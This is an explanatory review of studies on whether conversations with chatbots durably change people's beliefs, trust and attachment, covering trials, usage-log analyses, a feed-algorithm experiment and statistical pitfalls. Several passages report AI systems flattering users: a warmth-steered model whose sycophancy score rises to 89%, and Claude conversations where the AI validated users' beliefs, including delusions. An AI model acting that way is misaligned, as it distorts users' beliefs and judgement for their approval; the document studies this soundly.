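*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and four language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large). Each participant was randomly assigned one model and one topic, which was climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation, and had one conversation a week for four weeks. The website encouraged participants to challenge the AI. The models had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in participants' arguments and never to let them change the subject.

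Keeping the topic fixed is an advantage over the long follow-up of political persuasion, in which people discussed a different issue each time. But everyone in *Talk2AI* talked with an AI, so the study can't show how opinions would have developed over the same month without one. Random assignment allows causal comparisons only between the four models and between the three topics. Carrillo and colleagues present the conversations as a resource for other researchers and don't report how opinions changed from one week to the next.

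The questions would make such changes hard to measure anyway. Participants did not rate their opinion before the first conversation. After each one, they rated how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. Someone who reports a change of 25 out of 100 every week may have moved steadily in one direction, gone back and forth, or reported the same change four times. In one sample record, a participant is fully convinced of their initial arguments but says the conversation changed their opinion by 50. The conversation may have strengthened their view, or they may not have thought hard about the numbers.

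Trust in AI is easier to track because participants answered questions about it before every conversation, including the first. The researchers also checked that this questionnaire measured the same thing in all four weeks. A rise in trust could still have causes other than the conversations, such as people using AI more at work.

Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations, and 770 remained after quality checks. People who found the AI irritating or unconvincing may have been the first to leave. The results therefore come from people willing to argue with an AI about one topic for a month, who may be easier to influence than those who left.

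### Help with judging the news

A month of AI help might also change how well people judge things on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with news headlines and images, some real and some AI-generated. Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with an AI, judged them again, and then judged new items without help. The AI was GPT-4o with web search and instructions adapted from the debunking conversations of Costello and colleagues.

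Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the discussion than before it. The researchers had removed six of their original 55 items because the AI misjudged them, so the gain applies to an AI that is nearly always right.

The lasting effect is less clear. Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues suggest that AI may therefore harm people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. But people judged these items immediately after using the AI, near the end of a 40-minute session, and the researchers acknowledge that tiredness or short-term reliance on the AI could explain at least part of the fall.

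The judgements at the start of each session are a better test of lasting ability, because participants had not used the study's AI for two weeks. Accuracy on these judgements was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People don't seem to have learned much from the month of help, and it is unclear whether it made them less accurate.

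The end-of-session decline came almost entirely from fake items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items didn't improve, as it should have if people had become more willing to call everything real. They may have become less watchful. But the study had no comparison group that judged the news for a month without AI, and such a group might also have got worse, through boredom or because the later items were harder. The analysis is also small, covering 67 of the 105 people recruited.

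Even a real decline would be consistent with the evidence that debunking conversations can weaken a conspiracy belief for two months, because correcting a belief is different from improving the ability to judge. A person who learns that a picture of clashes in San Francisco is fake may remember this for months and still believe the next fake one, because judging a new picture requires knowing what to check and doing it without a reminder. She could also learn to check sources but forget which practice pictures were fake.

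Researchers should follow up on a corrected belief by asking about the same claim again, and on an ability by asking about new claims without offering help. Rani and colleagues could have reported both outcomes, since participants in weeks 2 and 4 also judged two items from the previous session, but the researchers left those answers out of their analysis.

Participants' sense of having learned something is a poor substitute for either test. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical of the AI and grew confident in it. One of them said in week 0 that the AI had taught them nothing, and in week 4 that it had taught them to compare sources. Average unaided accuracy did not improve, though some of these 18 may have done better than average. The categories are also rather loose, because the same participant's comments illustrate both growing scepticism and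 growing dependence.

How the AI helps may matter. People were somewhat better at spotting new fakes after conversations in which the AI had asked guiding questions (r = 0.29, p = 0.047), although they did slightly worse on the items they were discussing. Perhaps being questioned is slower than being told the answer but teaches more. However, the researchers looked for 21 conversational strategies, and testing that many could easily produce one result this weak by chance.

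### Liking the AI less and missing it more

The best evidence on habituation concerns people's preferences about AI itself. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with a language model for five to ten minutes each weekday over four weeks. Random assignment determined the model's manner, which ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and whether the conversations were about personal wellbeing or UK politics. About 91% of those who started reached the final session, and dropout did not depend on which version of the model they used.

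The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, so that adding it made warm replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They used five strengths, from −1 to +1. Steering is more complicated than giving the model written instructions, but it is harder for users to override. In simulated tests, users' requests for a different style shifted warmth by about four points on a ten-point scale in models with written instructions, but by less than 0.25 points in the steered model, which was tested at strengths slightly beyond those in the trial.

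The table compares people who used a warm version with people who used a cold one. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Average gap, warm minus cold | What happened to the gap during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 points | Shrank from about 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points (could be chance) | No clear change |
| Feeling connected and understood | 10.3 points | Shrank |
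| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Grew slightly |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 points | No clear change |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | Measured only before and after |
| Belief that AI is actually conscious | 4.9 points | Measured only at the end |

The warm AI's lead in how engaging people found it shrank by 62%. Habituation explains only about half of this, because ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. The effect therefore shrank partly because the comparison group changed, as in Corbett and Tangen's data. Kirk and colleagues point out that AI companies typically train their models on people's reactions to single interactions, and these reactions would exaggerate how much people like a warm AI after a month. They estimate that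 the typical model released in 2025 was already about as warm as a steering strength of 0.28. In their trial, most of the effects peaked at 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less.

The researchers interpret their results as a separation between liking and wanting, as happens in addiction, where people may crave something they no longer enjoy. There is good evidence that people with a warm AI wanted it more, but weaker evidence that this wanting grew. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations were "finished this week", and most of the increase came in the final week. On the first three Fridays the AI would be back on Monday, but on the last the question was about losing it for good. Comparing the warm and cold versions avoids this problem, because everyone was losing their AI, but the gap between them widened only slightly, and the change was barely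 statistically significant (p = 0.045).

The researchers also observed behaviour by letting people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and about 44% did. People with a moderately warm AI were the most likely to say goodbye, but many people with the coldest version did too, so the warm and cold groups did not differ clearly overall. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions. Saying goodbye is an uncertain sign of attachment, because people can do it out of politeness or in the hope of finally getting some warmth.

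Over the month, 23% of participants came to like the AI less but want it more. The study sorted everyone into four categories by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell, so random ups and downs alone would put many people in each. The difference between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm AI instead of a cold one, and for every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm AI instead of politics with a cold one.

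The most direct measure of a changed preference is people's rating of how likely they are to seek AI companionship in future. The gap of 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5) is between two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show how either compares with having no AI. Part of the gap could come from cold versions putting people off. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised the same rating by 7.5 points. People's stated intentions are also weaker evidence than their later behaviour.

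There was no sign that wanting more made people better off. After a month, people who used the warm and cold versions had nearly identical emotional and social health. The confidence intervals exclude differences larger than about a tenth of a standard deviation.

### Does the wish outlast the use?

Kirk and colleagues also ran a trial in which 1,506 other people had only one session with a warm or cold AI and answered a survey about a month later. The warm versions had no detectable effect by then. The two groups differed by 1.3 points in seeking companionship (p = 0.51) and 0.9 points in believing that AI is conscious (p = 0.40).

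The two trials don't establish that these preferences and beliefs change only with repetition. The people who used the AI for four weeks answered on their last day of use, while the people who used it once answered after a month without it. A single session might have had an immediate effect that faded, and any effect of four weeks of sessions might also fade. Retention can't be calculated for either group, because researchers asked each group about its intentions only once after use began. Researchers also recruited separately for the two trials and didn't randomly assign people between them.

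Retesting the four-week group a month later would have resolved much of this uncertainty. A remaining gap of 4 or 5 points in companionship ratings would suggest a new preference, while no gap would suggest that the AI had created a wish that lasted only while people used it. Even a temporary wish could matter outside an experiment, where people can keep using the AI after four weeks.

Guingrich and Graziano's trial shows how much results can depend on when they are measured, even while use continues. Every week, participants rated how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to, on a scale from 1 to 5. Replika users averaged 1.95 on day 7 and 1.94 on day 14, while word-game players averaged 1.46 and 1.49. On day 21 the groups no longer differed significantly. If the trial had stopped after two weeks, it would have suggested that a companion chatbot makes people want more company.

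The chatbot may have made people want company and then lost its novelty. The differences could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups on five outcomes at up to four points in time, enough for one or two differences to appear by luck. Someone who wanted company on day 7 would often still want it on day 14, so a chance difference on day 7 could show up again a week later. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships at any point, but with only 155 people completing the trial, they could easily have missed a small one.

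### Warmth, flattery and one-sided arguments

Warm AI systems also tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. When Kirk and colleagues gave their steered model a standard test of sycophancy, its score rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. People with a warm version therefore probably had an AI that agreed with them more, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

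People assigned to discuss politics also heard one-sided arguments, because the AI spoke in favour of each policy. But they chose their topics from a list of 25, so they didn't hear arguments for a single position all month.

Short experiments suggest that an AI can shift people's opinions without setting out to persuade them. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compared persuasion and sycophancy by having people rate their opinions before and after a voice conversation. Opinions shifted relative to the control group in every AI condition, even when the AI had no explicit instruction to persuade. The control group's two sets of ratings were highly consistent, with a correlation of 0.94. The experiment can't show whether weeks of such conversations would entrench an opinion or whether people would come to discount an AI that always agreed.

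To test whether the effects of repeated use add up, researchers could randomly assign people to a sycophantic assistant, a balanced one or an unrelated task, and hold weekly sessions on the same issue. They should measure opinions before and after each session. The rating before a session reflects only changes that lasted the week, so if it moves further every week, the effects are adding up. If people shift after each session but return to the same point by the next, the AI is only renewing a temporary effect. A final survey a month after the sessions end would show how much of the change remains.

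Average support for a policy would be a poor outcome measure in such a trial. A sycophantic assistant would push supporters further in favour and opponents further against, so the average might not change. Researchers would need to measure how far each person moves in the direction of their starting view. To allow for regression to the mean, they should compare these shifts with those of people who began with similar views but did not use a sycophantic assistant.

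### People who choose to use a chatbot more

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran another four-week trial, in which 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the chatbot and different kinds of conversation, but these assignments did not significantly affect outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes.

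This association doesn't show that heavy use harms people. People were randomly assigned a chatbot but chose how long to talk with it, and lonely people may talk for longer. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would help only partly. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and use the chatbot more because of it, and her data would look the same as those of someone the chatbot had made lonelier.

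The lack of differences between the assigned groups doesn't show that chatbots are harmless either. If every version made people slightly lonelier, comparing the versions would not reveal it. Guingrich and Graziano included their word-game group partly because earlier trials, including this one, had no control group.

The same ambiguity affects one of the more worrying suggestions in the research on warm AI. Kirk and colleagues found that people who were sadder to stop talking with the AI were also more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, and they discuss a possible cycle in which use creates demand for more use. But people who were drawn to AI companionship from the beginning would probably score high on both questions.

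Researchers could test for such a cycle by randomising the amount of use. They might encourage half of the participants to talk with a chatbot for half an hour a day and the other half for five minutes, then end the encouragement and record how much each group uses it over the following month. If the first group kept using it more, the earlier use would have caused some of the later use. Researchers could also compare loneliness between the two groups, regardless of how much each person actually used the chatbot, to find out whether heavier use makes people lonelier.

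## What data from deployed systems can show

In almost all the experiments described so far, researchers paid the participants and decided what they would do with the AI and for how long. Outside an experiment, people decide when to use an AI, what to ask it and when to stop. An effect that is reliable among paid participants may matter little if few people have that kind of conversation, or more than the experiments suggest if the people who do have it are unusually easy to influence.

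Conversations about politics seem to make up a very small part of ordinary use. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, which draws on two months of usage data from Anthropic, Claude's developer, reports that politics accounts for about half a percent of American conversations with the chatbot. Only 3% of those end in advice or a recommendation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a UK survey from around the 2024 general election in which 32% of chatbot users said they had used one for political information. The figures are compatible because someone who asks one political question among hundreds of others is included in the survey's 32% but adds very little to politics' share of conversations.

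### Signs of distorted judgement in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that might "disempower" users, meaning that users come to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

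A transcript rarely reveals what a person values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to distort the user's beliefs or value judgements. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as requests for help with code, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". A severe rating applied to beliefs if, for example, the AI confirmed a delusion, and to value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to the AI. Where the potential was at least moderate, Opus also checked for signs that the distortion had occurred, such as the user saying "you've opened my eyes" or regretting a message that the AI had drafted.

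| What the conversation might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

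The rates depend on a classifier that makes mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that margin includes rating a "moderate" case as "severe". Errors also matter more when severe cases are rare. If the classifier wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases in the table's first row. The initial filter erred in the other direction, discarding a little over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

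They also think the figures in the last column are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message the next day may never return to the conversation to say so. This is a good argument about regret, but for beliefs the figures could be too high. A user who says the AI has opened her eyes may have lost interest by the evening, or she may have believed the same thing before the conversation.

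The second possibility is serious because the AI most often distorted beliefs by validating what users had told it, and rarely by inventing something. Validation can affect a belief the user already held, because without the conversation she might have begun to doubt it. In the notation used earlier, the effect E(t) can be large even if A(t) stays constant, because C(t) can fall.

### How users rated these conversations

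The researchers ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average, whether the risk was to beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Users gave below-average ratings to conversations with signs that their value judgements or actions had really been distorted. This is partly true by definition, because regret was one of the signs. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect such beliefs, since a person who has come to believe something false has no reason to be dissatisfied. Anthropic notes that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and that the ratings probably overrepresent both very good and very bad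 conversations.

AI companies use people's preferences in training, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would like best. Claude wrote up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, and the preference model picked among them. Although users seemed to like disempowering replies, the replies the model picked were about as likely to be disempowering as those picked without it.

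Among the rated conversations, those with the potential for distortion became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. One explanation is that people became more comfortable revealing personal troubles or asking for advice as they got used to the AI. Another is that the people leaving ratings changed. As models improve, fewer users have simple failures to complain about, so conversations about personal matters make up a larger share of those rated. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

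### What a log leaves out

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her partner is manipulative, it says yes, and she writes that she is leaving him. The log doesn't record how convinced she was the day before, what she would have concluded after talking to a friend, or whether she still agrees with the chatbot a month later. Without a measure of users' earlier views, a comparison group and a later measurement, researchers can't calculate the immediate effect or how much of it lasts, however many conversations they analyze.

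Following the same people across many conversations would provide some evidence of lasting changes. *Who's in Charge?* covers only single conversations, partly for privacy reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,000 messages from 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong. Around half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as theories about faster-than-light travel. Records like these can show how a belief grew more elaborate from one conversation to the next, but not how often this happens to users in general or whether the same people would have developed similar beliefs without a chatbot.

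A provider can also combine logs with surveys. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combines automated classification of more than 3 million conversations, three months of usage data from about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, and a survey of more than 4,000 users about their experiences. The same approach could be used to study opinions if the survey asked for them directly and more than once. Asking people whether the AI has changed their mind can't replace those repeated questions about their opinions.

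### Switching X's feed algorithm on and off

Researchers have experimented with an older kind of deployed AI system, the algorithm that selects and orders posts on the social network X. In 2023 users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it, without X's cooperation. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could study the effects of both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

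| Attitude after seven weeks | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

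Switching the algorithm on moved all three attitudes in a conservative direction. On an index combining questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Neither party identification nor hostility between supporters of the two parties changed detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on any of these outcomes. Its estimated effect on the index was 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06. That interval excludes a reversal as large as the original shift.

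The experiment can't establish that the effects persist "even after users return to a chronological feed", as Nature Asia reported, because nobody had the algorithm switched on and then off again during it. The participants who had it switched off were a separate group who had been using it before the study began. Perhaps it had already changed their attitudes and the change lasted, or perhaps it had never influenced them much and there was little to reverse.

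The table fits the first explanation fairly well, because seven weeks with the algorithm brought newcomers close to people who had used it all along. But people who choose a chronological feed are older and better educated on average, and they use X more. The contrast between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them more alike, though they acknowledge that personality differences could still explain it.

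They also found a plausible reason the change might last. People whose algorithm was switched on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, and posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, conservative accounts' share of these people's chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the group that had never switched. Their new attitudes might therefore last only because they keep seeing posts from these accounts. The lasting change would then be in what they read, and the attitudes might fade if they unfollowed the accounts.

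The closest equivalent of a followed account in a chatbot may be a memory feature that carries information between conversations, so that a view the user once expressed influences later answers. Chatbots also mostly respond to what people ask, whereas X's algorithm shows political posts to people who may have opened the app for something else. About half of the posts in the algorithmic feed were political, compared with half a percent of conversations with Claude. The direction of the effect reflects what X promoted in the summer of 2023, so it is little evidence of the direction in which a chatbot might move people. But a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons, which a feed cannot do, so its effect need not be smaller.

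The experiment's lesson about method is easier to apply to AI. Taking an AI system away from its current users doesn't show how it affected them when they started using it.

### Bans, outages and panel surveys

Sometimes an event outside researchers' control, such as Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, leaves some people with access to an AI system and others without it. Researchers can compare how Italians changed when the ban began with how people elsewhere changed over the same days. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the difference is the effect of the ban.

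Economists have used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to study programming. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' code, although less experienced programmers became more productive without ChatGPT. To study people's views this way, researchers would need a survey that asked the same questions in Italy and in other countries before and after the ban.

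They would also have to deal with people who evaded it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) documents a rise in Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. *Beyond Code* (2025) explains the consequence. If *n* users live in the country and *c* of them find a way round the ban, then

measured effect = true effect × (*n* − *c*) / *n*

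If losing ChatGPT changed opinions by 2 points and 40% of users kept their access, the average change across all users would be only 1.2 points. The people who rely on the chatbot most are the most important to study, but they are probably also the most determined to keep it, so a ban may reveal least about them. A ban also shows only the effect of taking the chatbot away, as did the half of the X experiment that found no change.

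An outage is harder to evade and its timing is close to random, but a few hours without a chatbot are unlikely to change anyone's views for months. Staggered releases are more promising because some users may have a new feature for weeks before others do. Comparing the two groups is fair if the provider chooses the order at random. If paying customers get the feature first, the comparison mixes its effect with other differences between paying and non-paying users.

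*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* estimates how an election changes what people ask Claude by comparing states that held primaries in May with states that did not. The same comparison can't show how Claude changes voters, because campaigns influence voters in many other ways at the same time.

In a panel survey, researchers question the same people repeatedly, so they can at least establish whether people used AI before or after their views changed. They can't rule out that something else caused both the AI use and the change in views, which was also the problem with linking heavy chatbot use to loneliness. AISI says that evidence on how chatbots affect political beliefs is "hard to come by".

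Researchers can get closer to ordinary use by randomising access around a real decision. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters either a chatbot with access to the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide, and surveyed them three times in the weeks around the November 2024 vote. The chatbot improved voters' ability to answer in-depth questions about the ballot measures, but this gain in knowledge may or may not affect how people vote. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment on political attitudes in which some people would use a chatbot however they liked, but it has no results yet.

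### Experiments a provider could run

Companies that run chatbots could learn much more, because they control who gets which features. In a random holdout, a provider withholds a feature, such as memory, from a small random share of users. Surveying both groups later would show how access to memory affects people's views on average. It would not show how using a chatbot compares with not using one, since both groups have a chatbot. Withholding the whole product wouldn't show this either, because people can easily open a competitor's.

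To measure lasting changes, the provider has to randomise people rather than conversations. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes product tests that assigned a version of a software agent to each new conversation, so one person could use several versions. This works for comparing how people rate a conversation, but after a few months every user would have had much the same mix of versions, leaving no distinct groups to compare.

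Measuring how long an effect lasts requires a third group. A company could randomly assign new users to have memory permanently, for only two months, or not at all. The follow-up effect would be the difference between the second and third groups three months after the second group lost the feature. If the permanent users had moved further, continued use would be renewing or increasing the effect. Companies would normally prefer to give everyone the feature at the end of a holdout, but that would shrink the difference between groups even if nobody's views had changed back, because the comparison group would start to catch up.

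Providers may be unwilling to withhold something useful. They could instead encourage a random half of users to try it, for example with a message suggesting that they ask the chatbot about the measures on their ballot. Some people will ignore the message and others would have asked anyway, so researchers divide the difference in views by the difference in use:

effect of use = (difference in average views) / (difference in share of users)

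If 50% of the encouraged group asks the chatbot about the ballot, compared with 30% of the others, and the two groups' average views differ by 0.6 points, the estimated effect of asking is 0.6/0.2, or 3 points. This estimate applies only to people who asked because of the message, who may be quite unlike those who seek political advice unprompted. The estimate also assumes that the message changed views only through the chatbot. If the message reminded people of the election and they read the news instead, the estimate would be too large.

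Encouragement also requires many more people. Detecting an effect as large as the one on X, 0.12 standard deviations, would take about 1,100 people per group if everyone in one group used the feature and nobody in the other did. If use were only 20 percentage points higher in the encouraged group, the measured effect would be a fifth as large, so the experiment would need 25 times as many people, or about 27,000 per group. If one person in ten answered the survey, the provider would have to invite 270,000 per group. Most academic researchers probably couldn't do that, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could.

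Response rates could be much lower. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (2026) describes a business-planning chatbot with optional surveys before and after use. Ten people answered the first survey and four answered the second. In the X experiment, which paid people to return, most participants answered both surveys, but only 2,387 of the 4,965 let the researchers collect the list of accounts they followed. People who agree to have their opinions linked to their chats may be more trusting than other users, and perhaps easier to influence.

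How much a study intrudes on people's privacy depends on what the provider has to know. A holdout requires each person's group and survey answers, but nobody has to look at a conversation. An encouragement design also requires a record of whether each person used the feature. To find out which kinds of conversation changed people's views, the provider would have to link what people said in private to their political or moral opinions. It would also have to keep some record for months, whereas Anthropic normally keeps Claude conversations for only a limited period.

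A provider could reduce the risk to privacy by having a model label each conversation, then storing only the labels and deleting the text. Researchers could not then check the labels against the conversations or ask new questions about what the AI had said. Even the labels can be sensitive, because a count of a person's conversations about abortion could harm that person if it leaked. An outside institution could hold the survey answers, receive labels only for people who had agreed to share them, and destroy the link between answers and labels after the last survey.

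## What can make a lasting change look larger or smaller than it is

The final survey in a study measures a difference between groups of people, and factors other than the AI may have widened or narrowed that difference. Corbett and Tangen's trial on psychology misconceptions is a good case for studying these influences because its data are public, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues have reanalysed them in detail, and the two analyses partly disagree about what lasted.

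### One chatbot, two comparison groups

The chatbot argued against one group's misconception. The table shows how many points lower belief was in that group than in each of the other two.

| Comparison group | Just after | Ten days later | Two months later | Share left at two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat with the same model | 36.6 | 29.6 | 20.8 | 57% |
| Textbook-style passage | 9.8 | 12.9 | 8.2 | 84% |

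The chatbot group's advantage over the neutral-chat group clearly shrank, but probably more because belief in the myths fell in the neutral-chat group than because it rose again in the chatbot group.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues detected no change in the chatbot's advantage over the textbook passage. Corbett and Tangen had concluded that the two groups converged, because the difference between them was statistically significant just after the session and not at two months. But the first test used all 375 participants, and the second used only the 311 who had completed every session. Among those 311, the chatbot's advantage barely changed, from 8.7 points just after the session to 8.1 at two months. The two-month difference was not significant after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.098), but would have been without it (p = 0.039).

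To explain the supposed convergence, Corbett and Tangen suggested that the conversation might have made the correction feel clear and easy to accept without changing how people understood the subject, so its effect wore off faster. The idea is reasonable for persuasion in general, but their data give it little support. After the session, belief rose by 6.0 points in the chatbot group and by 4.5 points in the group that read the passage.

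The data also don't show that the chatbot's advantage over the passage was stable. The estimated loss is 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 5.1 points to a loss of 8.2. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a change larger than a chosen margin. The tests ruled out a change of more than 7.5 points but not one of more than 5. The chatbot's lead began at 9.8 points, so a loss of 7.5 would be about three quarters of it.

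The passage was also a rather weak comparison. A language model wrote each one in the style of a textbook, with instructions to address the misconception indirectly and never mention or refute it. A refutation text names the false belief, says it is wrong and explains why, and according to the research Corbett and Tangen review, such texts often work better than ordinary explanations. The chatbot's initial advantage might have been smaller against a good refutation text.

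Saying that an effect lasted therefore means little without stating what it was compared with and when it was measured. The right comparison depends on the decision. A lecturer choosing between a chatbot and a reading assignment needs the comparison with the passage, ideally a better passage. Someone who wants to know how far a chatbot can move people's beliefs needs the comparison with the neutral chat. The date matters too, because if the trial had stopped after ten days, it would have shown that the chatbot kept 81% of its advantage over the neutral chat and all of its advantage over the passage.

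### Extreme answers that drift back by themselves

The neutral group's belief fell although nobody had argued against it, and regression to the mean is probably part of the reason. An unusually high rating tends to combine a strong belief with some luck, such as a good mood or a hasty click near the end of the scale. The luck is unlikely to repeat itself. If *m* is the average rating of a statement and *r* is its reliability (here, the correlation between the same people's ratings on two occasions), then someone who rates it at *x* can be expected to give, next time,

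expected second rating = m + r(x − m)

If ratings of a belief average 40 and have a reliability of 0.7, people chosen because they answered 90 are expected to average 40 + 0.7 × 50, or 75, on the second rating. In a study without a comparison group, this 15-point drop would look like an effect of the chatbot even if the chatbot had done nothing.

This false effect would also look durable. People selected for unusually high first answers would tend to give more typical answers in every later survey, so their average would be about 75 after ten days, two months or a year. When a before-and-after study selects strong believers, regression to the mean therefore predicts a drop that doesn't fade.

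The size of the drift depends on the statement. In Corbett and Tangen's pilot study, ratings that people gave ten days apart correlated at 0.73 on average. Participants in the trial gave an average rating of 85 to the claim that people learn best in their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory, so a rating of 90 was close to average and should fall only to about 89. The claim that we use only 10% of our brains averaged 46, so a rating of 90 for that claim should fall to about 78. A trial's overall drift therefore depends on which myths its participants believe most.

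The timing in the neutral group fits this explanation. Among people who completed every session, belief averaged 89 before the chat, 85 just after it, 78 at ten days and 75 at two months. Regression is complete as soon as people answer afresh, whereas gradual learning from everyday life should have lowered belief at a steadier pace. However, the researchers had asked everyone to explain why they held the belief, and some may have looked it up afterwards. That would also produce an early fall, and we can't distinguish it from regression using these data.

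Regression to the mean can also hide a real effect. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot strengthens people's already strong beliefs by 5 points. If the researchers had chosen people who answered 90, they could see the average drop to 80 and conclude that the chatbot had made people more doubtful.

Researchers usually deal with this by selecting people first and randomising them afterwards, so that regression affects every group. If a comparison group isn't possible, they can measure people twice before the conversation, select participants by the first rating and use the second as the baseline. In the example, the baseline would then be 75 and the false effect would disappear. A comparison group of people who never had extreme views would not help, because their ratings would not drift in the same way.

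### Answers that people remember

The neutral group's ratings fell by about 4 points during the first session and by nearly 8 more over the next ten days. The first drop may have been smaller partly because people remembered their first answer or wanted to be consistent with it. Someone who has just rated a statement at 90 and explained why is likely to give a rating close to 90 again.

People's memory of their earlier answers can distort a retention figure even when the groups are randomised. A chatbot that argues against a belief gives people a reason to abandon their earlier answer, but a neutral chat about firefighters does not, so the neutral group's ratings may stay artificially high until people forget what they answered. If those ratings had already fallen during the session by the amount they fell over the next ten days, the chatbot's immediate advantage would have been about 29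 points instead of 36.6, and the 20.8 points left at two months would be 72% of it instead of 57%. This calculation attributes the whole ten-day fall to fading memory, so it gives the most that memory could explain between those two surveys. Some people may really have changed their minds in that time.

Memory can also make an effect look more durable than it is. A person who moved her rating to 30 after a conversation may recall that number ten days later and repeat it without thinking about the subject again. This is much less likely after ten months.

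*The AI's Poker Face* tried to limit such anchoring by asking only one question about feminism beforehand and surrounding it with questions about social media and climate change. It measured opinions only before and just after the conversation, so it doesn't show how well this works over longer periods. Researchers could test for anchoring directly by letting a random part of each group skip the immediate survey. If these people give the same answers at follow-up as everyone else, the immediate survey didn't affect later answers. Another random part could skip the first survey, as long as the researchers don't need it to select participants. Both checks reduce precision somewhat, because people who skip a survey can't be included in every comparison.

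### People who do not come back

At two months, 92% of the people who had read the passage were still in the trial, compared with 88% of the chatbot group and 80% of the neutral group. Differences this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.018). The people who read the passage had found their task the least engaging but were the most likely to return, so boredom isn't an obvious explanation.

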